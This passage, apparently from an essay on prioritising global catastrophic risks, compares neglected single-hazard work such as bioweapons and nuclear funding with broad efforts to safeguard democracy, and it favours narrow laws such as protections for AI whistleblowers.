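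Work on a single hazard can be surprisingly neglected by comparison, and a few million dollars can change a field that small. In 2020, according to Wiblin and colleagues, the international treaty banning biological weapons had four staff and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. Ord later reported that the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had stopped funding it.

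Ord worried that the idea of a risk factor could lead people away from such work. Almost everything affects a very broad factor, so one person may change it only a tiny amount, and people may use the idea to justify causes they already liked. 80,000 Hours has been cautious about the cause. It rated it a "potential highest priority" in June 2022, according to *Safeguarding liberal democracy*, a page in an online reference work. 80,000 Hours' own profile, which has the same title, is labelled exploratory and suggests that readers might do even more good by working on one of the organisation's top problems.

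Work on democracy looks most promising when it is narrow and concerns a country with a large influence on global risk. An election or court case that decides whether an American president can ignore Congress might affect the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics all at once, unlike a project on a single hazard. But few donors can be confident of changing the result.

Some laws reduce one hazard directly and also add a check on the executive. Examples are a law that protects AI employees who report dangers and one that gives a government's safety testers fixed terms and a duty to inform the legislature. Supporters of such a law have to win one vote in one legislature, which is much easier than reversing a country's democratic decline. The law would still be useful if the true AI multiplier were 1.
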